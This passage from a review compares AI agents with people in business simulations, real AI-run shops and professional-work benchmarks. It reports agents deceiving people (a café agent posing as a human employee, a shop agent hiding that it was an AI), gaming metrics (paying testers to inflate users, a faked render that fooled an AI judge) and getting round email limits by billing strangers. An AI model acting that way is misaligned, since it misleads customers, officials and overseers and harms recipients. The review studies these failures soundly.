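Scoring also doesn't explain why people led in the shop and agents led at football, although it makes the gaps hard to compare. The shop's score is an amount of money, while the football score is logarithmic. People led the best agent in the shop by a factor of 3.7, and a football manager with 3.7 times as much of everything would be ahead by roughly 44 points. Fable 5 led the best person at football by 16 points, which corresponds to about 1.6 times as much. Comparing averages would widen the agents' lead at football, because the six people averaged 23 points.

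A difference in memory does not explain why the football agents beat the people. The agents lost their conversation at every pause, which should have helped the people.

Effort is a more promising explanation. The shop's players spread their work over five days. If each of their 8,311 actions and look-ups took ten seconds, they worked for about 23 hours, more than twice as long as any football player. This estimate is rough because some of the look-ups may have happened automatically when a page loaded.

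Beginners' mistakes also do more lasting damage in the football game than in the shop game. In the shop, a bad product loses a few sales and incurs fines of ¥3 to ¥8, and the manager can remove it the same day. At the football club, wage commitments last for years. One player clicked through the early pauses because nothing bad seemed to happen, and the losses came seasons later. Players said that once the board began to lose confidence, they had no idea what to change. The agents mostly avoided these problems, perhaps because their training included a great deal of text about football management games, which gave them preparation that a first-time player lacks.

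The shop also offers much more to learn from. Its manager can compare 50 products and sees thousands of orders. A football manager gets one league position a year and can't easily tell whether a defeat came from the tactics, the opponent or luck. People may have done well in the shop because they learned quickly, and agents may have done well at football because they began with a sensible policy and avoided ruin. This explanation fits the finding from E-Commerce Bench that most agents failed to get better prices with experience.

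Knowing the market may also have helped the human participants. The shop uses real demand from June 2025 to May 2026, a year they had just lived through, while much of the models' training data was probably older. But the agents got a daily report on what shoppers were searching for, which should have reduced this advantage.

Neither study tests these explanations. A simple experiment would let the six football players try again in a new world, and let the agents do the same with their old notebooks. If people lost the first time mainly because they were learning the game, their scores should rise much more than the agents'.

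### How the football agents managed

Wang and colleagues also looked for habits that distinguish the better agents. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, −1 when they are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the table, "slow investments" means spending on facilities and promotions of young players, which take years to pay off.

| Habit | Fable 5 | A lower-scoring model | Correlation with score |
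|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of a season, relative to net worth | 80% | 196% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | −0.50 |
| Time left on a contract when renewal talks begin | 18 months | 10 months (Opus 4.8) | +0.45 |
| Slow investments per season, before and during the last four years | 2.4, then 0.8 | 2.4, then 3.3 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Change: −0.58 |
| Tokens used per run | 24 million | 194 million (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | −0.19 |

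The cash figure can exceed 100% because net worth counts excess cash at a discount. The discount also means that idle cash lowers the score partly by design, although a large reserve might be a sensible precaution in a real club.

With 15 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.52 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Only the correlation between the change in slow investments and the score is that strong, and it may be partly due to chance, because Wang and colleagues also tried several measures that didn't hold up. The link is still plausible, since slow investments made late in the simulation have little time to produce benefits. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, was still building facilities in year 19, with almost no time left to benefit from them. Token use had no clear link with the score, so thinking for longer did not reliably lead to better management.

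All the agents were poor at learning what sellers would accept. The program with access to hidden prices bought every player with its first offer, while the median model needed 30 offers per signing and Gemini 3.5 Flash needed 73. Fable 5 did best with nine, but this is weak evidence of bargaining skill because it made only about one offer every two seasons, so it must have bought roughly one player in 20 years.

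Wang and colleagues describe two ways agents' notes fail. GPT-5.6 Sol kept adding to its notebook and rarely removed anything, which made the current situation hard to find among old information. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max rewrote their notes so thoroughly each season that little of the earlier plan survived. Fable 5 kept a stable strategy and updated the facts around it. But GPT-5.6 Sol still finished fourth, and Haiku 4.5 came last despite changing its notes about as much as the average model, so it isn't clear how much note-taking style matters.

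Good notes also don't guarantee good decisions. One of the clearest cases of an agent finding the right policy and not following it comes from the Arena, a separate contest in which all 15 models managed rival clubs in one league. Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19 it noted that its reserves counted for less and should go into young players, but it finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent.

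The Arena also shows how much results can depend on the competition. Fable 5 won again, but with 76.3 points, and made 91 transfer offers instead of about ten. Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth. Ten different models won the league title, whereas the strongest runs had won it year after year against scripted rivals. The Arena was one run in one world, so small differences in its ranking mean little. It included no human players, so nobody knows how people would do against rivals that adapt.

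Some people showed strengths that were rare or absent among the agents. One person worked out a general rule, to sign players for the maximum five years because ability grows and money loses value, and applied it for the rest of the game. Another released cheap reserve players, found that the team needed them when others got tired or injured, and changed policy. Both resemble how those playing the shop game revised their choice of products. But each example is one person's account of one game, and most of the six people still lost their jobs.

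### Changing the job, the harness and the number of seasons

Comparing an agent with people shows how well it does the whole job, but not where it fails. *FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) tries to address this by changing one part of a football manager's job at a time. It has no human players and uses a different simulator, with about 120 clubs. It measures success mainly by league points.

The job has three versions. A Coach picks the team and tactics. A Recruiter also scouts and buys players. A Manager does all this and also sells players, answers offers from other clubs and is responsible for the budgets. The table shows league points over one season, averaged across eight runs in each of four situations, such as a struggling club with little money or a strong one that expects to win the league. In the simple harness, the agent sees the current state of the game and takes one action, with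 no memory of earlier ones.

| Model and harness | Coach | Recruiter | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, simple | 45.0 | 58.4 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Pi | 44.1 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simple | 46.1 | 58.1 | 46.8 |

Being able to buy players helped both models. Taking full responsibility as a Manager made little difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it erased almost all the gains GPT-5.6 Sol had made as a Recruiter. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly stopped acting as a Manager, skipping 57.9% of its decisions compared with 1.1% as a Recruiter, and it made 1.3 bids per season instead of 5.9.

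On match days, GPT-5.6 Sol skipped 58% of its decisions about the team as the Manager, up from 0.2% before, even though it had exactly the same choices to make. The increase appeared in all 32 pairs of runs. Extra work doesn't explain it, since offers from other clubs made up only 18 of the Manager's 1,544 decisions. Responsibility for the budgets may have made the agent cautious, since it also spent less, but the study doesn't test that.

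GPT-5.6 Sol is not passive in every management job. It was the most persistent agent in the online shop and finished fourth in FM-Bench, where it had full control for 20 years. Zang tested it only in the simple harness, so a different harness might have prevented the problem. An agent that does two parts of a job well may still fail when given the whole job, and testing the parts separately would not reveal this.

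The choice of harness mattered more than the choice between two DeepSeek models. As Managers, both models earned roughly two to six more league points a season in Pi, Claude Code and Codex than in the simple harness. Switching from the smaller model to the larger one changed the result by about one point at most. Some of the gains from the coding harnesses could be due to chance, but they show that a coding harness doesn't always harm management, although it seemed to in CEO-Bench.

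Results also changed over time. In a three-season test, DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code, which had no memory between decisions in this test, started slightly ahead of the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash in the simple harness but was six points behind by the third season. Zang then ran V4 Pro in Claude Code for ten seasons. Its points peaked at 85 in the third season and fell to 47 by the sixth, but it still collected 602 points in total, against 389 for a rule-based baseline.

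The fall came from a shrinking squad, a problem that a one-season test would have missed. The squad went from about 23 players at the end of the second season to 12 at the end of the fifth, mainly because contracts ran out. The simulator doesn't let agents renew contracts or see when they end, so this is partly a limitation of the test. But the agent could see how many players it had left, and over nine seasons it sold more players than it bought.

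Similarly, in one FM-Bench world, the ranking after five years had almost no relation to the final ranking, with a correlation of 0.19. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after five and ten years but finished 12th.

### Beginners and professional managers

Comparing agents with beginners can show that a better result is possible. In MerchantBench, people without experience earned ¥217,600, so an impossible market doesn't explain the agents' low profits. In FM-Bench, the best human player lasted 20 years despite playing for the first time. The comparison is also useful to anyone choosing between an agent and an untrained person.

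Four of the six players were dismissed, but with so few players, the true rate among similar beginners could be anywhere between about 22% and 96%. Motivation also matters, because players with no stake in the result may rush decisions that someone with a salary to lose would study carefully. Real managers also aren't a random sample of beginners, since many people who would fail never get the job or don't keep it. The best of six beginners is therefore a crude substitute for a working manager.

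A score of 90.9 therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5 manages better than a professional, and the agents' poor results in the shop don't mean that every professional would beat them. EnterpriseArena comes closest to comparing professionals with agents. The finance professionals did better, but there were only two of them, too few to support a firm conclusion.

A stronger human baseline would include experienced managers as well as beginners. Everyone would practise until they knew the controls, then play in several new worlds, with rewards based on their results. The researchers would record the hours and outside tools each person used. Even then, professionals might do worse than their experience suggests, because they could use little of their local knowledge in a simulated club with invented players.

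## AI agents in charge of real shops and start-ups

AI agents running real businesses face problems with suppliers, employees and websites that no simulator includes. Their customers, unlike simulated ones, don't follow rules that somebody wrote, and may walk past a shop for reasons its manager never learns. Since 2025, companies have given agents real money to run an office fridge, a boutique, a café and several online start-ups. Each business ran only once, and people always helped, at least with physical work and legal papers. The models the companies name are all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

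### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It was told to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, built the system with Anthropic, and its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as its wholesaler, without telling the agent.

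Claudius was good at finding suppliers. It quickly located two for a Dutch chocolate milk that someone requested, and it started taking advance orders after a customer suggested it. But the shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes, which had become a craze in the office, and sold them for less than it had paid because it had quoted prices without looking up the cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and it kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

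Discounts were a constant problem. Claudius gave Anthropic's employees 25% off. When one of them told it that they made up 99% of its customers, it agreed that this was a good point and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Agents in simulated companies also worked out the right policy and then failed to follow it. In Claudius's case, Anthropic suspects that training contributed, because developers train Claude to be helpful to whoever is writing to it. Customers could ask it for discounts directly, and nobody in those conversations argued for protecting the shop's profits.

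Many customers made the agent's job harder by trying to get it to misbehave for fun, which ordinary shoppers would rarely do. But finding customers was easier than for a normal shop. They were curious colleagues who were already a few steps from the fridge, so the agent never had to persuade anybody to visit.

### Procedures, tools and a chief executive

The shop did much better in its second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to the company's offices in New York and London. Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed several things besides the model:

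- Information. The stock list now showed what the agent had paid for each item, a customer database kept track of orders, and a web browser let the agent compare suppliers.
- Payment. The agent could send a payment link and collect the money before ordering.
- Procedures. When somebody asked for a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time before answering. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic.
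- Colleagues. One new agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom clothing and gifts. Another, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive.

Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes. A rule to look up the cost before quoting a price, for example, replaces a judgment with a step that can be checked. People wrote these rules after watching the agent fail, so some of the improvement came from people specifying more of the work. That makes it weaker evidence about whether the agent could have run the shop under the first phase's setup.

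The chief executive agent helped much less. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each gave up the full price of a sale. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message, it said the business was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, but sales so far were $2,649.20, so the gap was $12,350.80. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

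Anthropic's explanation is that both agents were the same underlying model and shared its blind spots. That seems right for discounts, since a manager with the same tendency to please customers as the shopkeeper is a poor check on it. Clothius was more useful than the manager, perhaps because it had a separate job and left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

It isn't possible to say how much the newer models contributed, because the tools and instructions changed over the same months and employees grew tired of haggling. People still approved every purchase and rescued the agents from awkward deals. Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to agree in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to catch shoplifters, although it had no authority to hire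 and the wage was well below California's minimum.

The system did worse with customers outside Anthropic. Wall Street Journal reporters tested a machine in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away its entire stock, which bankrupted it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic had invited them to look for weaknesses, so the test doesn't show how the machine would have done in an ordinary office. But it suggests that the profits at Anthropic depended partly on customers who had stopped trying to exploit the agent.

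The business had become less unusual by then. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven such machines at AI companies and related firms, with agents choosing stock, prices and suppliers.

### A boutique with a three-year lease

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in an expensive part of San Francisco. The company gave $100,000 to an agent named Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening, and told it to run a profitable shop. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the company's founders signed the three-year lease, helped with permits when the agent struggled, and promised to step in when needed. Luna did most of the rest. It found painters and builders, instructed them by phone, paid them, advertised for staff and held interviews.

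*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in the name of its AI agent, Luna, describes how Luna divides decisions with people. Luna handles orders, prices, staff schedules and the website mostly alone, and takes broken tools and strategic uncertainties to a "Board". Nobody outside the company has verified this account. The strategic uncertainties matter most for judging open-ended planning, so a log of what the Board decided would be more informative than the number of orders Luna placed alone.

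Luna stocked the shop with an odd mix of goods. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), citing The New York Times, lists books about mushrooms, packs of cards, incense, and candles in every size and scent, which Luna kept ordering. The agent also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff, then put them on sale. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* adds misprinted mugs and $700 worth of prints of Luna's own art. The goods had no price labels, so customers had to ask by telephone. A mug cost $28 and a bar of soap $10. Co-founder Axel Backlund nevertheless told Observer that Luna set prices well.

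Soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing The New York Times.

A loss of that size could come mostly from fitting out and stocking the shop, which any new shop must pay for, or mostly from trading at a loss. The figures that Andon Labs and Luna have given the press are enough to estimate roughly how much came from each. Observer reports that Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and monthly revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. It isn't clear whether those costs include the goods sold, so the table shows both cases. For the case where they don't, it assumes that goods cost half their sale price.

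| Do Luna's costs include goods? | Monthly trading loss | Over four months | Remainder of the $62,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | $6,300–8,300 | $25,000–33,000 | $29,000–37,000 |
| No | $10,300–11,300 | $41,000–45,000 | $17,000–21,000 |

The second row looks more likely. Rent is $7,500 a month, and two full-time employees at the $22 to $24 an hour that Spider's Web reports would cost another $7,600 to $8,300. Together these exceed $14,300, though the staff may have worked shorter hours. The remainder covers the fit-out and the first stock, and some of it may still be held as unsold stock.

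The Ukrainian site bzh.life, citing Bloomberg, reported initial losses of about $13,000. If that already included the start-up costs, the shop lost another $49,000 afterwards, more than either row allows for. Perhaps some early bills arrived late, or trade was worse than Luna estimated. In any of these cases, much of the loss came from running the shop and would not disappear with time alone.

Luna may also have misjudged how far the shop was from breaking even. It calculated that sales of about $500 a day would cover the costs, bzh.life reports, and its revenue estimate is roughly half that. But $500 a day is about $15,000 a month, which would cover rent and wages but leave almost nothing for goods. If goods cost half their sale price and the $14,300 excludes them, the shop would need about $28,600 a month, roughly four times its estimated revenue.

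Visitors' accounts fit the low revenue. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes few customers and two employees with apparently nothing to do, and an account that Slashdot relayed in September describes a visit when there were no customers. Each account covers only one moment of one day. Still, a shop that newspapers around the world have written about should have more curious visitors than an ordinary new boutique.

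Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, doubts that the shop has any clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The founders say they want to learn what agents can do, and they didn't expect the shop to make much money. An owner who needed the money would probably have stopped the candle orders, changed the stock or closed the shop. Andon Labs mostly let the mistakes stand, so the shop's loss reflects Luna's own performance better than a carefully supervised shop's loss would. The founders also plan to replace the model as better ones appear, so later results may reflect a different model's performance.

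### An agent as an employer

YC-Bench, the simulated start-up with eight employees, tests how an agent divides work among staff. An agent managing real employees also has to respond to their requests, and Luna almost never refused one. According to Entrepreneur, it approved every request for time off. Seven of these requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed. LobsterBlog, summarising Andon Labs' study of its first four months of AI managers, says that Mona, the agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm, also approved every request for time off.

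A generous manager could have approved most of these requests and found somebody to cover. With two or three employees, any model that can write software can easily work out whether anyone is left to open the shop. Luna made a similar mistake on its opening weekend, when it scheduled nobody and had to find an employee at the last minute. As in YC-Bench, the agent had the facts and the ability to use them but didn't check.

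The agents excused all 27 late arrivals with phrases such as "no worries". Entrepreneur attributes all 27 to Luna, while LobsterBlog's count covers both the shop and the café. Luna also posted one employee's salary in a public Slack channel and often sent messages late at night and at weekends. When an employee who had forgotten her credit card asked for an advance on her wages, Luna offered to send the money through an account it didn't have.

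In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believes this was the first dismissal by an AI manager. Luna had earlier written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days lead to a written warning and continued lateness can lead to dismissal. But the handbook "disappeared" from its memory for weeks, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The company's staff had to remind Luna of the rules and ask it to review the employee's record. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna then left it to a person to tell the employee.

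Accounts differ on how much of the decision was Luna's. Andon Labs calls its part a reminder and says it hadn't been sure that current models would dismiss anyone. LobsterBlog, citing TIME, says that Luna first recommended a formal warning and chose dismissal only after a manager at Andon Labs made clear that they wanted that outcome. If so, the episode is poor evidence that an agent can make a hard decision about an employee, because Luna may only have been agreeing with the manager.

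Luna's first answer may have been the better one. LobsterBlog reports that nobody had received a warning for lateness, and the handbook prescribed a warning as the next step. Luna seems to have applied the rule correctly once it had the rule in front of it again. It failed in the weeks before, when no single event prompted it to check whether the lateness had become a pattern.

Luna may have been lenient because helpfulness training makes agents too eager to please, or mainly because it lost track of its own rules. A better memory would change little in the first case, but keeping the handbook in view might be enough in the second. The handbook incident suggests a memory problem, but training better explains the leave requests, which Luna approved even though it could see the schedule.

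The employees had unusual protection because Andon Labs employs them, guarantees their pay and reads their messages with the agent. They may have felt freer to arrive late than they would under an owner who depended on the shop. They also repaired some of Luna's mistakes. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told The New York Times that she has to "boss the boss". Another employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had. He worried more about the agent's failure to run the shop profitably.

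### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café in spring 2026 with Mona, an AI agent, in charge. To hire a barista, the agent advertised the job, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). It also found suppliers, designed the menu and dealt with permits. These tasks take persistence and a lot of correspondence, but each has a clear end, such as a signed contract or a permit.

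Mona was not always honest. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it posed as an Andon Labs employee because it believed that officials would give a person priority. Luna had similarly not told every job candidate that it was an AI, explaining to Andon Labs that disclosure might put off good applicants.

Ordering stock has no such end, and Mona did it badly. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, in which the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

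Each of these orders addresses a real problem and sounds sensible in writing, but somebody standing in the kitchen would have seen the difficulty at once. Mona had only messages and records to go by, so part of its trouble was a lack of local knowledge. A better model could make up for that by asking the baristas before it ordered. A human manager working remotely would probably avoid the mistake with the oven, but might make some of the others in the first week.

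Sales in that week were 10,000 kronor, about $1,070, which had to go towards ingredients, rent and two baristas' wages. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, a news digest, gives a later total of 44,000 kronor and mentions that Mona accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity. The Hustle says the café, like the shop, is struggling to make a profit. Without the café's costs, the sales figures don't show how far it is from making one.

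### Good code and no customers

Andon Labs' agents didn't have to program, so their mistakes can't be compared with how well they write software. A trial by Bottleneck Labs, a small AI company, allows this comparison. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, under the name Saul, took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already on sale. The agent had a Mac, an email account, $350 and 24 hours, and was told to grow the business as much as possible, "now".

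Saul began by checking the app's cash, users, subscriptions and release status. It found several things to improve, identified the right places in the code and made some of the changes. It then sensibly decided, without being told to, that its time would be better spent on finding customers than on more engineering.

Saul made almost no progress with customers. Reddit and Product Hunt blocked it as a bot, and it couldn't log in to Apple's and Meta's advertising services. It sent many emails to people who had tested the app. It asked the founder of a patients' group for permission to advertise on the group's forum. He gave it, and when the forum's defences stopped the agent from posting, he agreed to post the message himself. In the last 12 hours, Saul changed the price six times, from $4.99 a year to lower prices and finally to zero.

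Saul's worst decision was to pay $99.50 for 50 testers to raise its user count and to offer them an incentive to buy the app, which meant the business would have paid for any sales to them. Like a coding agent that games its tests, Saul raised a number that looked like growth. This is consistent with the concern that checkable rewards teach agents to satisfy a measure, but people under pressure also buy followers and fake reviews, and one agent's behaviour can't show that its training was the cause.

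At the end, the app had 66 users, up from 61, and no new revenue. The agent's cash had fallen by $99.50. Bottleneck Labs reported a loss of $447 in its headline, and the difference is probably the cost of running the model, which the company counted as a loss in its next trial.

This is the closest available comparison of engineering and business skill in one agent, but it is imperfect. Bottleneck Labs judged the engineering "excellent" without scoring it, while it measured the business by revenue. A correct change to a program is also visible the same day, but 24 hours is very little time to find a paying customer for a health app, so even a person who did everything right might have earned nothing.

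Several obstacles had little to do with business judgment. Websites block bots, and a person would have got past most of those checks in seconds. One payment service was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested the service properly. Chrome used up the computer's memory and froze Saul for three hours, an eighth of the trial. Although Saul had shown itself competent with code, it failed to manage the computer and never noticed what had caused the freeze.

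### Seven start-ups in 72 hours

Bottleneck Labs removed some of these obstacles in a second trial in August 2026. It gave seven models $300 each, a way to take card payments, and web tools that could get past bot checks. The agents had 72 hours to make as much money as they could, and each had to choose its own business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents together spent about $360 of their $2,100 and earned nothing except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The models cost another $2,800 to run.

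The businesses that the company describes were plausible, and a competent programmer could have delivered them:

- Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public software projects for faults. It sent free reports to the projects' owners, and one developer wrote publicly that he found his useful.
- Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite CVs. It collected hundreds of addresses from an online forum for job seekers and wrote to them so often that one complained of about three emails a day.
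- GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair a company's web page within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages to possible customers and got no reply.

Qwen got around email services' sending limits by issuing invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails each invoice to the customer. It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was legitimate. Grok did the same for smaller amounts, and the total reached $12,431. When Bottleneck Labs found out, it stopped both agents and cancelled every invoice.

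The workaround was clever engineering. The agent met an obstacle and found another route through the available tools, a habit that serves a programmer well when a library is broken or a server refuses a connection. But the email limit existed to protect the recipients, and a business that bills strangers destroys the trust it needs to sell them anything. The agent treated a social limit as a technical fault, though this is only one interpretation of two agents' behaviour. It suggests one way that software skill could make an agent a worse manager.

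Other agents did too little. Nearly all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Waiting can be reasonable after sending offers, since people take time to answer, but it makes less sense with a 72-hour deadline and no customers. This inactivity resembles GPT-5.4's passivity in EnterpriseArena.

Only 11 genuine visitors came to the seven businesses' websites. If one visitor in 50 bought something, 11 visitors would still produce no sale about 80% of the time, so the trial is weak evidence about whether the services were worth buying. It does show that the agents attracted very few potential customers, even though they had most of their money left. The advertisements they bought appeared only 76 times.

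Bottleneck Labs benefits from attention to dramatic failures, and both headlines focus on them. It also told the agents to get results fast and set no limits on how. Instructions to build a business that would last a year might have led to less spam. The company did publish full records of the second trial, so others can check its account of the agents' decisions.

### The missing human founder

One business can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. An agent can forget its own staff rules, close a shop by approving everyone's leave, and send invoices for work that nobody ordered. Two of seven agents sent false invoices, but with so few agents, the true share under the same conditions could be anywhere between about 4% and 71%. Journalists are also more likely to report strange failures than routine successes.

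The losses are even harder to interpret. Many human-run businesses lose money in their first months, and a boutique with $7,500 in rent and an unusual range of stock might have failed under any manager. To know how much of the $62,000 was due to Luna, Andon Labs would need a similar shop with a human manager, the same money and the same freedom from interference. Nobody has published such a comparison.

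Office vending machines would be an affordable way to compare human and AI managers. Andon Labs had seven in 2025, with similar customers and stock. It could assign some to people and some to agents, give both the same budget and paid help, and swap the machines after three months so that a good location didn't favour either side. Customers shouldn't know whether they are writing to a person or an agent, because much of what Claudius lost went to people who enjoyed testing what an AI would agree to.

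## Professional assignments graded against human work

None of the real businesses that agents ran had a matching business run by people for comparison. Professional assignments are easier to compare because a person can do the same job and an expert can judge both results. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents each use human work as a standard in a different way. TheAgentCompany, an older test, has no human results but includes both software and office tasks in one simulated firm. All four tests go well beyond programming, but each specifies in advance what the agent should produce.

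### Experts choosing between two deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. The researchers chose mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied the document, spreadsheet or other file they would have delivered. A task takes a person about seven hours on average.

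For 220 of these tasks, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and compares the professional's work with the model's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's work at least as good as the professional's. The graders could sometimes guess the source, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so part of the score depends on the grader's taste.

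Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) lists 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Experts preferred the human's work in only about a quarter of comparisons, though OpenAI both made the model and ran the test. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June. That version compares models only with one another, so it can't show how far they are ahead of or behind professionals.

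In the original study, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions. GPT-5 followed instructions better but lost on formatting, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers then told it to convert its pages to images and look at them. It inspected its work in 97% of attempts, up from 15%, the squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 could already check its work before this change. Like the agent in Anthropic's office shop, which quoted better prices once it had to look up costs first, it improved when people required a step they had previously left to its judgment.

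### Projects a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger pieces of work. It includes 240 projects in 23 categories, such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Most were past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

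Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, though agreement was easier to reach because nearly every project at launch was a clear failure.

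The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives a top score of 16.1% for July.

Some of this rise may come from the harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newest ones have up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. But agents already had much more time and better software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, so newer models or the critic probably account for most of the gain since then.

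Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults they found in about 400 evaluations of the first agents' work. Some deliverables had more than one.

| Fault | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Files that contradict each other | 14.8% |

One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The agents often couldn't see what was wrong with their own work, especially if checking it meant playing a game or rotating a 3D model.

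An AI judge can be fooled by work that looks better than it is. For one project, which included a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that supposedly showed the model. A judge has to open the model to notice the fake. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, GPT-5.5's score rose from 6.3% to 17.9%. This also suggests why developers can't train agents on design projects as easily as on software, since an agent could earn rewards from such a judge by making convincing fakes.

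### Bankers, consultants and lawyers

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find their way around a project that is already under way. The paper comes from Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Teams of professionals took roles such as partner and analyst, and each spent five to ten days on an invented project, such as a growth strategy for a wellness company. They exchanged emails, did research and produced reports. This created 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each.

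Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete with those files, 160 each in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. One of the simplest is to calculate a company's price–earnings ratio from the share price in one file and the earnings in another. Experts estimated that the average task would take 1.8 hours. Other professionals who did 96 of the tasks took 1.4 hours on average and found minor problems in about a tenth of those 96.

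Each task has a checklist of one to ten items, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. A language model grades the work and agreed with human experts on 98.5% of items. The best agent at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time. Agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 solved 40% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts but only 11% in all eight. Every model failed every item in at least 40% of its runs. Weaker models often got stuck in loops, and Kimi K2 Thinking reached the 250-step limit in 30% of its runs.

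The launch results also differed by profession. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed for the five models with the highest overall scores.

| Model | Banking | Consulting | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8 | 12.4 | 23.9 |
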